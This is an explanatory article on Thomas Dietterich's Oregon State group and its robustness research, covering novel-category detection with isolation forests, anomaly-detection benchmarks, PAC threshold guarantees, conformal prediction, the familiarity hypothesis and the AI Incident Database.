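# Tom Dietterich's students and collaborators and their influence on robustness research

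## Who worked with Tom Dietterich, and what problem did they share?

Thomas G. Dietterich is a computer scientist who helped found machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data rather than following hand-written rules. He joined Oregon State University in 1985 and is now professor emeritus there. He first became known for combining several learned models into one and for MAXQ, a method for splitting a long task into subtasks that a program can learn separately. A continuing theme of his work, according to the university's research biography, *Thomas G. Dietterich*, is building AI systems "that know their own limitations". He pursued that theme with his students, with his faculty colleagues Alan Fern, Prasad Tadepalli and Weng-Keen Wong, and with co-authors elsewhere. They studied robustness, the ability of a system to keep working acceptably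 when conditions differ from those its designers planned for or trained it on.

### The insect classifier

A project on stream insects illustrates the problem they faced. Scientists judge the health of a freshwater stream partly by the insects that live in it, and the US Environmental Protection Agency surveys streams this way every year. Collectors net stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies, and experts then identify each specimen at least to its genus, which is slow. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) describes how his group trained a computer vision system to identify the insects. The training images covered 54 taxonomic groups, which included most of the relevant insects of the Pacific Northwest, and the system did well on a separate set of test images.

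Then the group considered using the system on real net samples, which also contain leaves, twigs, worms and insects from outside the 54 groups. The system had been trained discriminatively, which means it learned only the boundaries between the classes in its training data. These boundaries divide all possible images into 54 regions, so the system labels every leaf as an insect. Sometimes a leaf fell near a boundary and got a low-confidence label, but when the group set the system to reject low-confidence cases, the equal error rate (the error rate at the setting where both kinds of mistake are equally common) was more than 20%. The system rejected about one in five known insects as novel and accepted about one in five novel items as known insects.

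This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The leaf belongs to a novel category, a class of object absent from the training data. The group calls such objects "aliens" in some papers. Open category detection means deciding whether an input belongs to a novel category before classifying it, and other researchers call the same task open set recognition. The stream is an open world, a setting in which a system will encounter objects, events or hazards that its designers did not model. An out-of-distribution input is any input from a different source than the training data, whether or not its category is new. If a photograph of a mayfly is blurred, the system should still name the mayfly. Corruption robustness is a system's average accuracy on inputs degraded by ordinary causes such as noise, blur or snow.

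To catch the leaf, a system can compute an anomaly score, which measures how unusual an input is, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more leaves but also throws out more good insects. Researchers therefore often compare detectors by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a particular threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

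A system has calibrated uncertainty if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers, or an interval, that contains the true one at a rate the user chooses, provided that new data resemble the old. The leaf does not meet that condition, because no set of the 54 names contains the right answer.

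### The 2016 address

Dietterich told the insect story in February 2016, in his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He worried that governments and companies were starting to put AI into cars, operating rooms, stock markets, power grids and weapons before it was reliable enough. He listed five things such systems must withstand: mistakes by their human operators, badly specified goals, cyberattack, errors in the system's model of the world, and aspects of the world that the model leaves out. The address deals with the last two. Dietterich used "known unknowns" for things the model represents as uncertain and "unknown unknowns" for things it omits. The unknown unknowns interested him most, because they would remain even if engineers dealt with everything else.

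Dietterich gives two reasons not to build a complete model. First, nobody can list every precondition of an action. To start, a car needs fuel, a charged battery, and a tailpipe with no potato in it. Second, completeness wouldn't help a system that learns. Error rises with the complexity of a model and falls with the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an impossible amount of data.

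The rest of the address lists eight ideas. For the known unknowns, robust optimisation looks for the plan that does best against an imaginary adversary who may alter the problem's numbers within a fixed budget. For one common type of classifier, regularisation, the standard practice of penalising complicated models, is equivalent to robust optimisation, and the strength of the penalty is the adversary's budget. Risk-sensitive planning maximises the average of the worst outcomes, say the worst tenth, instead of the average of all outcomes. In the address's example, this raises the worst-tenth average from 3.06 to 3.94 but gives up some of the best results. Robust inference covers methods that reason with sets of probabilities, or that choose a medical test by whether later tests could still overturn the diagnosis.

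The link between caution and robustness is exact in the planning case. Suppose an adversary can multiply the probability of each step by some factor, as long as the results remain valid probabilities and the factors along any course of events multiply to no more than η. Yinlam Chow and colleagues had proved that the best policy against this adversary maximises the average of the worst 1/η of outcomes. Maximising the average of the worst tenth therefore protects against errors in the model up to a combined factor of ten.

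None of this helps with a leaf, because the model has no variable for it. Dietterich first suggests detecting that the model has failed before acting on it. His group placed an anomaly detector in front of a classifier, trained it on the letters A and B, and tested it with the other 24. It beat conformal prediction, but to miss fewer than 5% of the novel letters it had to reject half of the familiar ones. A second option is to use causal models, because knowledge of what causes what carries over to new situations better than knowledge of what tends to occur together. A third is to use a portfolio of different methods, so that one can succeed where another fails. SATzilla, a program that picks among solvers for logic puzzles, solved 92% of a set of 1,490 within the time limit, while the best single solver solved 80%. The last option is to expand the model, though each added fact may introduce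 an error that then spreads.

Dietterich presented these ideas as the AI community's, and most of them came from other people. Shie Mannor and his collaborators did much of the mathematics linking caution to robustness. The Oregon State group concentrated its effort on its own contributions, which were the work on insects and letters and the detector placed in front of the classifier.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, helped fund this work. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, lists a recommended grant of $200,000 and describes the aims. The team would build anomaly scores into conformal prediction so that a classifier could handle new classes. It would also design planning algorithms that rule out unsafe actions before looking for the best one, and that ask people for help. Fern, Dietterich and colleagues (2017),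 in *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, define the classification problem formally. The training data come from classes 1 to M, the test data come from classes 1 to M + N, and the system must detect when an input belongs to one of the N extra classes. They set a similar goal for programs that learn by imitation, which should detect situations unlike any in the demonstrations.

The team found early on that existing methods handled novel classes badly. They ran conformal prediction on top of random forests, a standard type of classifier, and it met its guaranteed accuracy on familiar classes. But Kumar reports that more training data made the results on novel classes worse, because the forest assigned the new objects to familiar classes with increasing confidence. A deep network trained on ordinary photographs behaved similarly when the team tested it on images from a computer game.

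### Students

Dietterich's home page, *Thomas G. Dietterich*, lists more than seventy former students and staff together, mostly without saying who was which; at least one of them, Jed Irvine, was a software engineer. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Thomas Glen Dietterich* lists 14 doctoral students, who finished between 1990 and 2009. The University of Illinois' *Thomas Dietterich*, a notice for a 2016 alumni award, credits him with supervising the research of 47 graduate students. The additional students are presumably master's students and later doctoral students missing from the genealogy.

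Dietterich's early doctoral students mostly worked on making learning accurate or useful. Ghulum Bakiri (1991) developed error-correcting output coding with him. The method gives each class a string of bits, trains one classifier per bit, and picks the class whose string is nearest to the result. This makes it robust to a few errors by its own classifiers, but it would not have solved the insect classifier's problem, because the nearest string always belongs to a known class. Wei Zhang (1996) applied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, to industrial scheduling. Dragos Margineantu (2002) studied learning in cases where some mistakes are more serious than others, a concern close to the later safety work, and went on to Boeing.

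Joint papers are better evidence than either list for identifying who worked directly on robustness. Andrew Emmott was first author, with Das and others, of the group's 2013 paper on test problems for anomaly detectors, *Systematic Construction of Anomaly Detection Benchmarks from Real Data*. He continued the subject in his 2020 thesis, *A Benchmarking Study of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms*. Its file name in the university's repository suggests it was for a master's degree. Si Liu, a statistician, led the work on a mathematical guarantee for detecting novel categories. Oregon State University's *Publications by Thomas G. Dietterich* lists her co-authors on the 2022 journal version as Risheek Garrepalli, Dan Hendrycks (then a student at Berkeley), Fern, the statistician Debashis Mondal and Dietterich. Garrepalli, who also wrote a master's thesis, now works on deep learning at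 Qualcomm.

Jesse Hostetler's background was in planning. According to a profile by the ARCS Foundation Oregon, he worked on abstraction, which means treating similar situations as one so that a planner has fewer to consider. He wrote with Fern and Dietterich about strategy games in 2012, and a decade later he wrote with Dietterich about using conformal prediction to bound how a plan will unfold.

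The genealogy does not list these four or Sean McGregor, who earned his doctorate at Oregon State and whose career is discussed below. Dietterich's home page lists all five but doesn't name their supervisors, so we can't assume that each was his doctoral student. Fern co-wrote the 2013 benchmark paper, the work on novel categories and the strategy-game paper with Dietterich, and much of this work came from a shared laboratory.

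### Fern, Wong and Tadepalli

*Advances in Anomaly Detection* (Dietterich, Fern and colleagues, 2020) lists twelve people in that laboratory: Dietterich, Fern, Wong, the statisticians Sharmodeep Bhattacharyya and Mondal, and seven others, including Emmott, Garrepalli and Liu.

Wong had worked on anomaly detection the longest. Before he came to Oregon State, he worked with Andrew Moore at Carnegie Mellon on spotting disease outbreaks early. In 2002, eleven years before the group's benchmark paper, they published an algorithm that searched emergency department records for any group of patients, such as elderly people from one part of a city with breathing trouble, that made up a far larger share of recent cases than of past ones. Some of the many possible groups will look alarming by chance, so the algorithm also tested whether chance could explain the most striking one. Wong therefore brought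 at least as much expertise in anomaly detection to the collaboration as he gained from it.

Fern's field was planning and reinforcement learning, which he had studied at Purdue before joining Oregon State. He continued his own research there, including a 2013 paper with Hostetler and Brian King on switching between strategies in real-time computer games. His influence on the robustness work is clearest in the grant. A classifier can decline to answer when it encounters an object of an unfamiliar kind, but a moving robot or car still has to act. Half of the project dealt with imitation and with looking ahead for unfamiliar situations, which were part of Fern's area of research, and his name comes first on the project's 2017 slides.

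Tadepalli's documented part is smaller. He too works on reinforcement learning and planning, and he and Dietterich published together on hierarchical methods in the 1990s and 2000s, including a way for a program to discover a MAXQ hierarchy itself. The printed address thanks both him and Fern for suggestions, but he is not among the twelve people named in 2020. He was a long-standing colleague in a neighbouring field, and nothing in these records suggests that he co-wrote the group's anomaly detection work.

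### Near misses and the AI Incident Database

For his doctorate, McGregor simulated vegetation growth and fires on a tract of public land over a hundred years to study which fires to put out. In *Sobering Up on AI Progress w/ Dr. Sean McGregor*, an interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, he says the answer is complicated, partly because people differ in how much risk they prefer to take. He then started the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did.

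McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, argues that companies kept repeating each other's mistakes because the field had no shared record of them. The AI Incident Database gives each incident a number and files all the press and trade reports about it under that number. Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, had 18 reports at the time. A company about to launch automatic translation could search for "translate" and find the case of a man whom police arrested after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The database had just over 1,000 reports in 2020. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counts more than 3,300.

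McGregor is still executive director of the AI Incident Database, according to its *About* page. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Sean McGregor* names him as co-founder and lead research engineer of AVERI, which Into AI Safety describes as a non-profit for auditing frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day.

Dietterich had meanwhile come to a similar concern from another direction. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) starts from studies of nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids that run dangerous technology with very few accidents. Researchers call these high-reliability organisations and credit them with five habits: they are preoccupied with failure, distrust simple explanations, always keep a few people fully aware of what is going on, practise handling surprises, and let anyone raise an alarm and stop work. The preoccupation with failure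 bears most directly on unknown unknowns. These organisations assume they can fail in ways they have not yet seen and that are too rare to learn from by experience. So they study near misses and take a long stretch without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.

Dietterich concludes from this that AI systems should watch for anomalies and near misses in their own behaviour, their human team and their surroundings, and that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability. His example is face recognition by the South Wales police, which over 15 deployments caught 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms. He gives the false alarm rate as 91.3%, which is the share of alarms that were false, not the share of familiar letters that the detector rejected, as in the 2016 address. Officers at a desk could check each alarm, but an officer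 with a body camera in an armed confrontation could not. The note is a short argument without experiments, and it does not explain how AI could carry out its boldest proposal, which is to detect complacency or hubris in a team and halt operations.

No source says that Dietterich's note led to McGregor's incident database. A link is plausible because McGregor had been in Dietterich's group, the note came out two years before the database paper, and a database of incidents is a natural way to collect near misses. McGregor explains that in aviation an "incident" is an event that substantially raised the risk of an accident. But he names the aviation database and a public register of computer security flaws as his inspirations, and he does not cite Dietterich. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) also traces the goal of McGregor's database to aviation. A common origin in the study of industrial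 accidents explains the resemblance well enough.

Later writing on AI safety drew on that literature, sometimes through Dietterich and sometimes directly. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, cites him for the point that AI developers can learn from high-reliability organisations. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) urges every organisation that deploys AI to set up channels for reporting near misses. It cites organisational researchers for the idea, including Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, whose work Dietterich's note is also based on.

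## How did the Oregon State group detect anomalies, and what could it guarantee?

The group placed an anomaly detector in front of its classifier and trained both on the same examples. If an input's anomaly score exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the input and can take a safe action. Otherwise, the classifier classifies the input as usual.

With this design, catching more than 95% of the novel letters in the letter test meant accepting a 50% false alarm rate. Dietterich points out that the task is easier if a system can wait and compare its latest batch of inputs with the previous one, because a difference between whole batches is easier to detect than a single odd item. But a car that encounters an unfamiliar object cannot wait to collect a batch.

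The group therefore had to find the best available detector and to choose a threshold without any labelled examples of novel items.

### Isolation forests

The detector in the letter test was an isolation forest, a method that Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou published in 2008. It works because random cuts quickly separate an unusual item from the rest. To build one tree, the program picks a measurement at random, say body length, and cuts the data at a random point between the smallest and largest values. It cuts each part again in the same way until every item is alone. An item's depth is the number of cuts needed to isolate it.

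Suppose a sample contains 1,000 insects between 5 and 15 mm long and one 60 mm twig. The first cut on length falls at random between 5 and 60 mm, so it has a 45 in 55 chance, about 82%, of landing above 15 mm and isolating the twig. A typical insect needs more than ten cuts. The number of cuts, or depth, depends heavily on chance in any single tree, so the forest averages it over many trees, often 1,000, and gives points with a short average depth a high anomaly score.

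Each cut uses only one measurement, so a forest can miss an item whose measurements are unusual only in combination. The Oregon State group tried rotating the data at random before cutting. Kumar reports that this helped when the measurements were strongly correlated.

### The benchmarks

Researchers had no agreed way to compare anomaly detectors and mostly tested them on private data from one application or on artificial data. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015), Emmott, Das and colleagues turned 19 public data sets into 25,685 test problems, building on the group's smaller 2013 collection.

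A fair test needs anomalies that come from a different real process than the normal items, not just extreme normal items. The group therefore started with data that others had collected for classification or prediction, on subjects such as spam, handwritten digits and wine. If a data set had two classes, the smaller one supplied the anomalies. If it had several, the group sorted the classes into two sets that were as hard as possible to tell apart. If the value to be predicted was a number, such as a quality score, the group split the data at the median.

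The group then varied four things: how closely the anomalies resembled normal items, how rare they were (from 0.1% to 10% of the data), whether they clustered, and how many useless measurements the data contained. It made each useless measurement by randomly shuffling the values of a real one among the items.

The group tested eight algorithms on all of these problems. Robust kernel density estimation and an ensemble of Gaussian mixtures estimate how densely the data fill the space around each item. The one-class support vector machine and support vector data description draw a boundary around most of the data. Local outlier factor and angle-based detection compare an item with its neighbours. The other two were the isolation forest and LODA, which combines many histograms of the data projected onto random directions.

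On 41% of the problems, none of the eight algorithms had an AUROC clearly better than that of a random ordering. This share was 73% when anomalies made up 0.1% of the data and 25% when they made up 10%. Part of the difference arises because no problem had more than 6,000 items, so 0.1% means at most six anomalies, too few to prove that a moderately good detector beats chance. The source of the data mattered even more. All eight failed on 97% of the problems made from a data set about yeast, but on fewer than 5% of those made from one about page layouts. A researcher who tests on only a few data sets could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on which ones they choose.

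After the group left out the impossible problems, the isolation forest did best, the two boundary methods did worst, and the other five performed similarly, according to Kumar. Dietterich (2020) said in a talk at Carnegie Mellon University that the isolation forest handled useless measurements best, perhaps because a large forest averages out their effect. It also came second on clustered anomalies, which he could not explain. Other researchers adopted the test problems. *Automating Outlier Detection via Meta-Learning* (2020), which is about automatically choosing a detector for new data, uses more than a dozen of them.

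### Why small samples are enough

Good anomaly detectors work on data with many measurements per item, and they need surprisingly few examples, even though every item in such data is far from every other and so is, in a sense, an outlier. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues offered an explanation in their 2016 paper *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection*.

Finding outliers by estimating the density of the data around each item, the obvious method, takes far too much data. Halving a standard density estimator's squared error takes about 11 times as much data with 10 measurements per item, and more than 11,000 times as much with 50.

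An isolation forest solves an easier problem, because it only has to learn how often items fall inside certain boxes. Each chain of cuts marks out a box, such as "longer than 15 mm and lighter than 2 grams". Siddiqui and colleagues call any such region a pattern. A small box will contain few items whatever the data look like, so they divide the share of the data inside it by the share that would fall there if the data filled the space evenly. An item counts as anomalous if it falls inside any pattern with a low enough ratio. The rare pattern also shows a person why the item was flagged.

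They proved that a program can, with high probability, estimate all these ratios accurately at once from a sample whose size grows roughly in proportion to the complexity of the family of patterns. For boxes, the standard measure of complexity is twice the number of measurements, so going from 10 measurements to 50 requires about five times as much data, other things being equal.

Their experiments used three data sets, with 9, 10 and 50 measurements, and between 16 and 32,768 training examples. Accuracy levelled off at around 1,024 examples in all three, and the number of measurements made little difference. The theorem explains the small effect of the number of measurements better than it explains the levelling off at around 1,024 examples. With 10 measurements, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof gives a sample size of more than five million, even on the most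 favourable assumption about the size of the boxes.

The theorem also doesn't explain why more data sometimes made detectors worse. Kumar reports that several detectors did best with 500 to 2,000 examples and got worse with more. Siddiqui and colleagues think this happens because more data make a detector better at finding rare patterns, including some that don't interest the user. On a data set about forest cover, patterns with a single cut did better than more complex ones, however many examples the group used.

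### Learning from an analyst

Rare items are often uninteresting, so an analyst looking for fraud may have to check many odd but innocent transactions before finding a fraudulent one. Das, Wong and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection*, shortened this search by using the analyst's feedback about which items matter to reorder the list.

An ordinary isolation forest gives every part of the forest the same influence on the score, while the new method gives the parts adjustable weights. *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries* (2019) describes the steps and reports how astronomers applied the method to their own data. The program shows the expert the item with the highest score. If the expert agrees that it is an anomaly, the weights stay the same and the program shows the next item. If the expert disagrees, the program changes the weights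 so that confirmed anomalies score higher than the items the expert has dismissed. The trees never change, so each update takes little computation even for large data sets. Das and colleagues found that the method did significantly better than a forest without feedback.

Shubhomoy Das continued the work at Washington State University. *Active Anomaly Detection via Ensembles* (2018) used the trees to produce short descriptions of groups of anomalies and to show the analyst a more varied selection. Das, Islam and colleagues extended the method to streaming data in *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (2019).

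Feedback improves the ranking, but a system that acts without an analyst still needs a threshold.

### The 2018 guarantee

A designer who has only known items can set the threshold for a chosen false alarm rate, because they can observe those items' scores. For safety, the share of novel items that the system misses usually matters more. Measuring that share directly would require labelled novel items, and a designer who had those could train the classifier on them.

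Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, solved this with a second sample. Besides the clean training data, the designer collects unlabelled items from the place where the system will work, such as the contents of a stream net. A fraction *a* of these are novel, but nobody knows which ones. For any threshold, let F be the share of scores at or below it. The unlabelled sample is a mixture of known and novel items, so

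F_mixed = (1 − a) × F_known + a × F_novel

and therefore

F_novel = (F_mixed − (1 − a) × F_known) / a.

Everything on the right-hand side is measurable except *a*, which the designer has to supply. If *a* is 0.10, then 1,000 unlabelled items include 900 known and 100 novel ones. If F_known is 0.95 and F_mixed is 0.86 at some threshold, then 860 of the 1,000 items score at or below it, and 855 of these should be known (95% of 900). The remaining five must be novel, so F_novel is 0.05. At this threshold, the system catches 95% of the novel items and raises false alarms on 5% of the known ones. The program repeats this calculation at every score in the two samples and picks the highest threshold at which F_novel is no more than the target, because the highest threshold gives the fewest false alarms.

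Overestimating *a* is safe. If the designer in this example assumes 20%, the formula gives (0.86 − 0.80 × 0.95) / 0.20 = 0.50, which would mean that half the novel items escape. The program responds with a lower threshold, so it catches more novel items and also rejects more known ones. In general, assuming a larger fraction *a′* raises the estimate of F_novel by

(a′ − a) × (F_known − F_mixed) / (a × a′).

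This is never negative if F_known is at least as large as F_mixed at every threshold, which is true of any detector that tends to give novel items higher scores.

Underestimating *a* is dangerous. For example, suppose 98% of known items and 30% of novel items fall at or below a higher threshold, so that F_mixed is 0.912. A designer who assumes *a* is 7% when it is really 10% gets (0.912 − 0.93 × 0.98) / 0.07, or about 0.009. The system then appears to miss fewer than 1% of novel items when it really misses 30%.

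Even with the right *a*, small samples give only rough values of F_known and F_mixed, and dividing by *a* magnifies the error. The guarantee has the form that learning theorists call "probably approximately correct", or PAC: with high probability, the result falls short of the target by no more than a small amount. If ε is the allowed shortfall in the detection rate and δ is the allowed chance of failure, each of the two samples needs more than

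n = ½ × ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − a)/a)²

items. For a target of 95%, an allowed shortfall of five percentage points and 95% confidence, this comes to about 315,000 items per sample when 10% are novel. When 1% are novel, it comes to about 35 million.

### Simulations and image tests

Liu and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with nine measurements per item. Novel items differed greatly from known ones in three or four of the nine. They aimed to catch 95% of novel items and ran each setting 100 times. The last column below gives the sample size the theorem would need to guarantee the detection rate that 95 of the 100 runs reached.

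| Novel share | Size of each sample | Novel items caught | False alarms | Size the theorem requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 71.0% | 3.3% | 275,039 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 91.8% | 5.4% | 9,309,633 |
| 10% | 100 | 90.6% | 10.1% | 28,043 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 95.1% | 2.7% | 861,861 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 95.0% | 1.4% | 379,279 |

In the top row, the unlabelled sample contains one novel item on average, so the program has almost nothing to learn from. With 10,000 items and a novel share of 10%, the method met its target with samples 1/86 the size the theorem requires. The theorem gives a worst-case bound, and these data were far from the worst case.

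The estimate of F_novel is a difference between two noisy curves, so it can fall where it should rise, or even become negative. The standard fix is to smooth it into a curve that only rises. In the 10,000-item, 10% setting, smoothing increased false alarms from 2.7% to 19.2%, so the group kept the raw estimate.

Real data were harder, with false alarm rates between 3.6% and 26.9% on six ordinary data sets in the 2018 tests. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues reran the tests for the journal version, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (2022), and got rates from 0.06% to 85.05%. At a 95% target, the space shuttle data produced almost no false alarms, but about four in five known items in the forest cover data were falsely flagged.

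The journal version also gives full results for images. For handwritten digits, the group treated 1, 3 and 7 as known. With 10,000 items in each sample and 10% of them novel, the system caught 93.6% of the novel digits and rejected 34.0% of the known ones. For Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the group trained a neural network on 200 categories, treated 800 others as novel, and computed the anomaly score from the network's confidence. With 5,263 items in each sample, the system caught 91.2% of the novel photographs but rejected 63.8% of the known ones. At these sample sizes, the theorem guarantees detection rates of at most about 67% for the digits and 56% for the photographs, so the method again did much better than its guarantee.

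A detection guarantee is of little use with a poor detector because the system raises too many false alarms. If the scores were random, the program could still catch 95% of novel items, but only by rejecting about 95% of all items. A usable system therefore needs a detector that separates known from novel items well, because changing the threshold can't make up for poor separation.

### What the guarantee assumes

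The designer needs an upper bound on *a*, but Liu and colleagues explain that unlabelled data cannot provide a useful one in general. If 10% of a net sample is novel, the same scores would fit a sample in which 20% is novel and half of the novel insects look exactly like known ones. The bound therefore has to come from another source, such as a biologist's experience or a hand check of part of the sample. It also has to be tight. On the shuttle data, with a target of 98%, raising the assumed share from 10% to 10.8% increased false alarms from 2.2% to 33.9%.

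For designers who have no bound on *a*, the journal version compares nine ways of estimating it, one of them new. Several estimates were close to the true value when there was enough data. The paper recommends computing three of the estimates and, if they disagree, using a method called C-ROC. This advice is questionable for safety, because C-ROC tended to underestimate *a* in the group's simulations.

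The guarantee also requires later novel items to be of the same kinds, in the same relative proportions, as those in the unlabelled sample, although their overall share of the data may change. This assumption is reasonable for a stream survey but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, it fails against an attacker, who can search for inputs that get low anomaly scores.

It is doubtful for driverless cars too. In an interview with Kumar, Dietterich suggested collecting the unlabelled sample from cars on highways around the world, and said the method could guarantee, with high probability, to find 99% of new objects. But the guarantee covers only the kinds of object those cars had already driven past, so it would not apply to a new kind of vehicle that appeared on the roads a year later.

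## Can a deep network tell when its answer should not be trusted?

Most classifiers report a probability with each answer, so the simplest way to decide whether to trust an answer is to check that its probability is high. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated. Conformal prediction offers a related guarantee for any classifier.

### How conformal prediction sets its threshold

The method needs a calibration set of labelled examples held out from training. For each example, the program computes a misfit score, such as one minus the probability the classifier gave the correct class. It then sorts the *n* scores from lowest to highest. For a guarantee of 1 − δ, the threshold is the score at position (1 − δ)(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 examples and a 90% guarantee, this is the 90th score. When a new input arrives, the program outputs every class whose misfit score is no higher than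 the threshold.

Dietterich and Hostetler (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories*, outline why this works. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the misfit score of its correct class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. The argument holds for any kind of data and any classifier, though a poor classifier will often output a long list of classes.

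When an item belongs to a novel category, the best the program can do is output nothing, which happens when every known class fits worse than the threshold. This warning is unreliable because it can become less frequent as the training data grow. In the group's early experiments, random forests trained on more data were more confident that novel items belonged to known classes, and higher confidence means fewer empty outputs. Dietterich (2021) accordingly put calibration and prediction sets under "closed world" and the detection of novel categories under "open world" in his lecture course *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence Part 3*.

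### Are the features or the detector at fault?

For photographs, the anomaly detector that the group put in front of its classifier needs more meaningful input than raw pixels. A deep network turns an image into a few hundred numbers, called features, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Its final layer computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, by adding up the features with weights specific to that class. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. The features also give each image a position in a "feature space", where researchers hoped novel images would lie far from known ones.

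Deep networks mostly can't tell when their answers should not be trusted. In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, Garrepalli (2022) trained a network on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs, and treated the other 20 as novel. He repeated this for five choices of classes. An isolation forest applied to the network's features scored an AUROC of 0.51, about the same as guessing. Local outlier factor, a nearest-neighbour method, scored 0.44, which means it tended to rate novel images as slightly more ordinary than known ones.

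Using a low value of the largest logit, or "max logit", as a sign of novelty, Garrepalli got a score of 0.72, compared with 0.68 for the largest probability. One likely reason is that probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. An image that fits every class badly can still get a high probability for one class if it fits that class slightly better than the rest.

Detection can be poor because the features have lost the information that sets novel images apart or because the detector fails to use it. To distinguish these causes, Garrepalli trained an "oracle" detector on features labelled as known or novel, labels that a real detector would not have. If even this detector did badly, the features had lost the information. He also produced oracle features by training the network on both the known and the novel classes. The table gives the AUROC for his best type of network,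 which he trained to both classify and reconstruct images.

| Features | Detector | CIFAR-10 (6 known classes, 4 novel) | CIFAR-100 (80 known classes, 20 novel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Max logit | 0.787 | 0.724 |
| Ordinary | Oracle | 0.983 | 0.828 |
| Oracle | Oracle | 0.997 | 0.857 |

Garrepalli concluded that better detectors offered the largest gains, although features also needed improvement when there were many known classes. The first conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the oracle detector learned from examples of the same novel classes that it later had to find. Its score shows that the features contain the information, but without such examples there may be no way to tell which information matters. His networks also reached only about 56% accuracy on CIFAR-100, when the best published figure was around 75%. He found that better classifiers had better features for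 detection, so 0.72 probably understates what max logit can do.

A network that learns what whole images look like, rather than only how classes differ, should in theory keep more of the relevant information. Garrepalli tested this with autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. The autoencoders scored 0.99 on handwritten digits but no more than 0.61 on CIFAR-10. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) studied similar failures, in which models assigned higher probability to images from a different source than to images like their training data. They attributed these failures to errors in the models' estimates. They also proved that no detector is guaranteed to beat chance without an assumption about which novelties matter.

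### The familiarity hypothesis

Sagar Vaze and colleagues at Oxford found that a well-trained ordinary classifier using max logit, a very simple score, could match purpose-built detectors. To explain this, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that the score works mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. On this account, a network that has never seen an elephant produces low logits because the elephant's head doesn't activate the features of known animals, not because the network detects the trunk and tusks.

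As part of their evidence, they trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the features of images from all ten. Training had pulled the known classes outwards into six clusters, while most images from the other four classes stayed near the centre. This explains why methods that look for outliers fail, because the novel images are not outliers. Known images strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with about six for novel images.

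The missing features could have belonged to the background, so Dietterich and Guyer ran a second experiment with photographs that had an outline of each object available. They trained a network on eight classes, including dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven others, including cats, cars and sofas. Then they blurred the object in each photograph and left the background sharp. If a feature's value changed, the feature depended at least partly on the object.

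This let them work out why each novel image got a low score. In the image that looked most novel, features that signal a familiar pattern, or the lack of an expected one, lowered the max logit by 7.3 compared with an average known image, and all other object features lowered it by 0.2. Across the 857 novel images, familiar patterns that normally support a class accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

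The hypothesis is partly true by construction, because max logit only adds up evidence for and against known classes. A tusk could still have lowered the score by activating features that count against every known animal, but the experiment shows that such features contributed almost nothing.

Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions:

- **Max logit should beat the Mahalanobis method**, which measures how far an image's features are from the average of the nearest class. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.88 against 0.60, and on a harder test with 1,000 known classes it scored 0.73 against 0.52. Garrepalli's results had already made this a safe bet.
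- **Hiding a known object should make it look novel.** When they blurred the known objects, AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54.
- **Training on extra classes should help, even if the system never has to recognise them.** With ten known and ten novel classes from CIFAR-100, adding the other 80 to the training data raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89. This is the most useful result in practice, but it is weak evidence for the hypothesis, since almost any theory would predict that richer training gives better features.

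The hypothesis implies specific failures. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, gives the example of an elephant with wings. A network trained to recognise elephants will classify it as one, because all the familiar parts are there and the wings don't affect the score. If a tree hides most of an ordinary elephant, the system may raise a false alarm. A photograph of a dog and an unknown animal will pass as familiar, because the dog alone produces a high logit. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the separate objects first and scoring each one.

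Novel classes that closely resemble known ones are a further problem, since they share most of the familiar features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap" and describes networks confusing such classes with known ones at high confidence. Dietterich also notes that many novel images land inside the clusters of known classes, where no score based on those features can pick them out.

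### Attacks on familiarity scores

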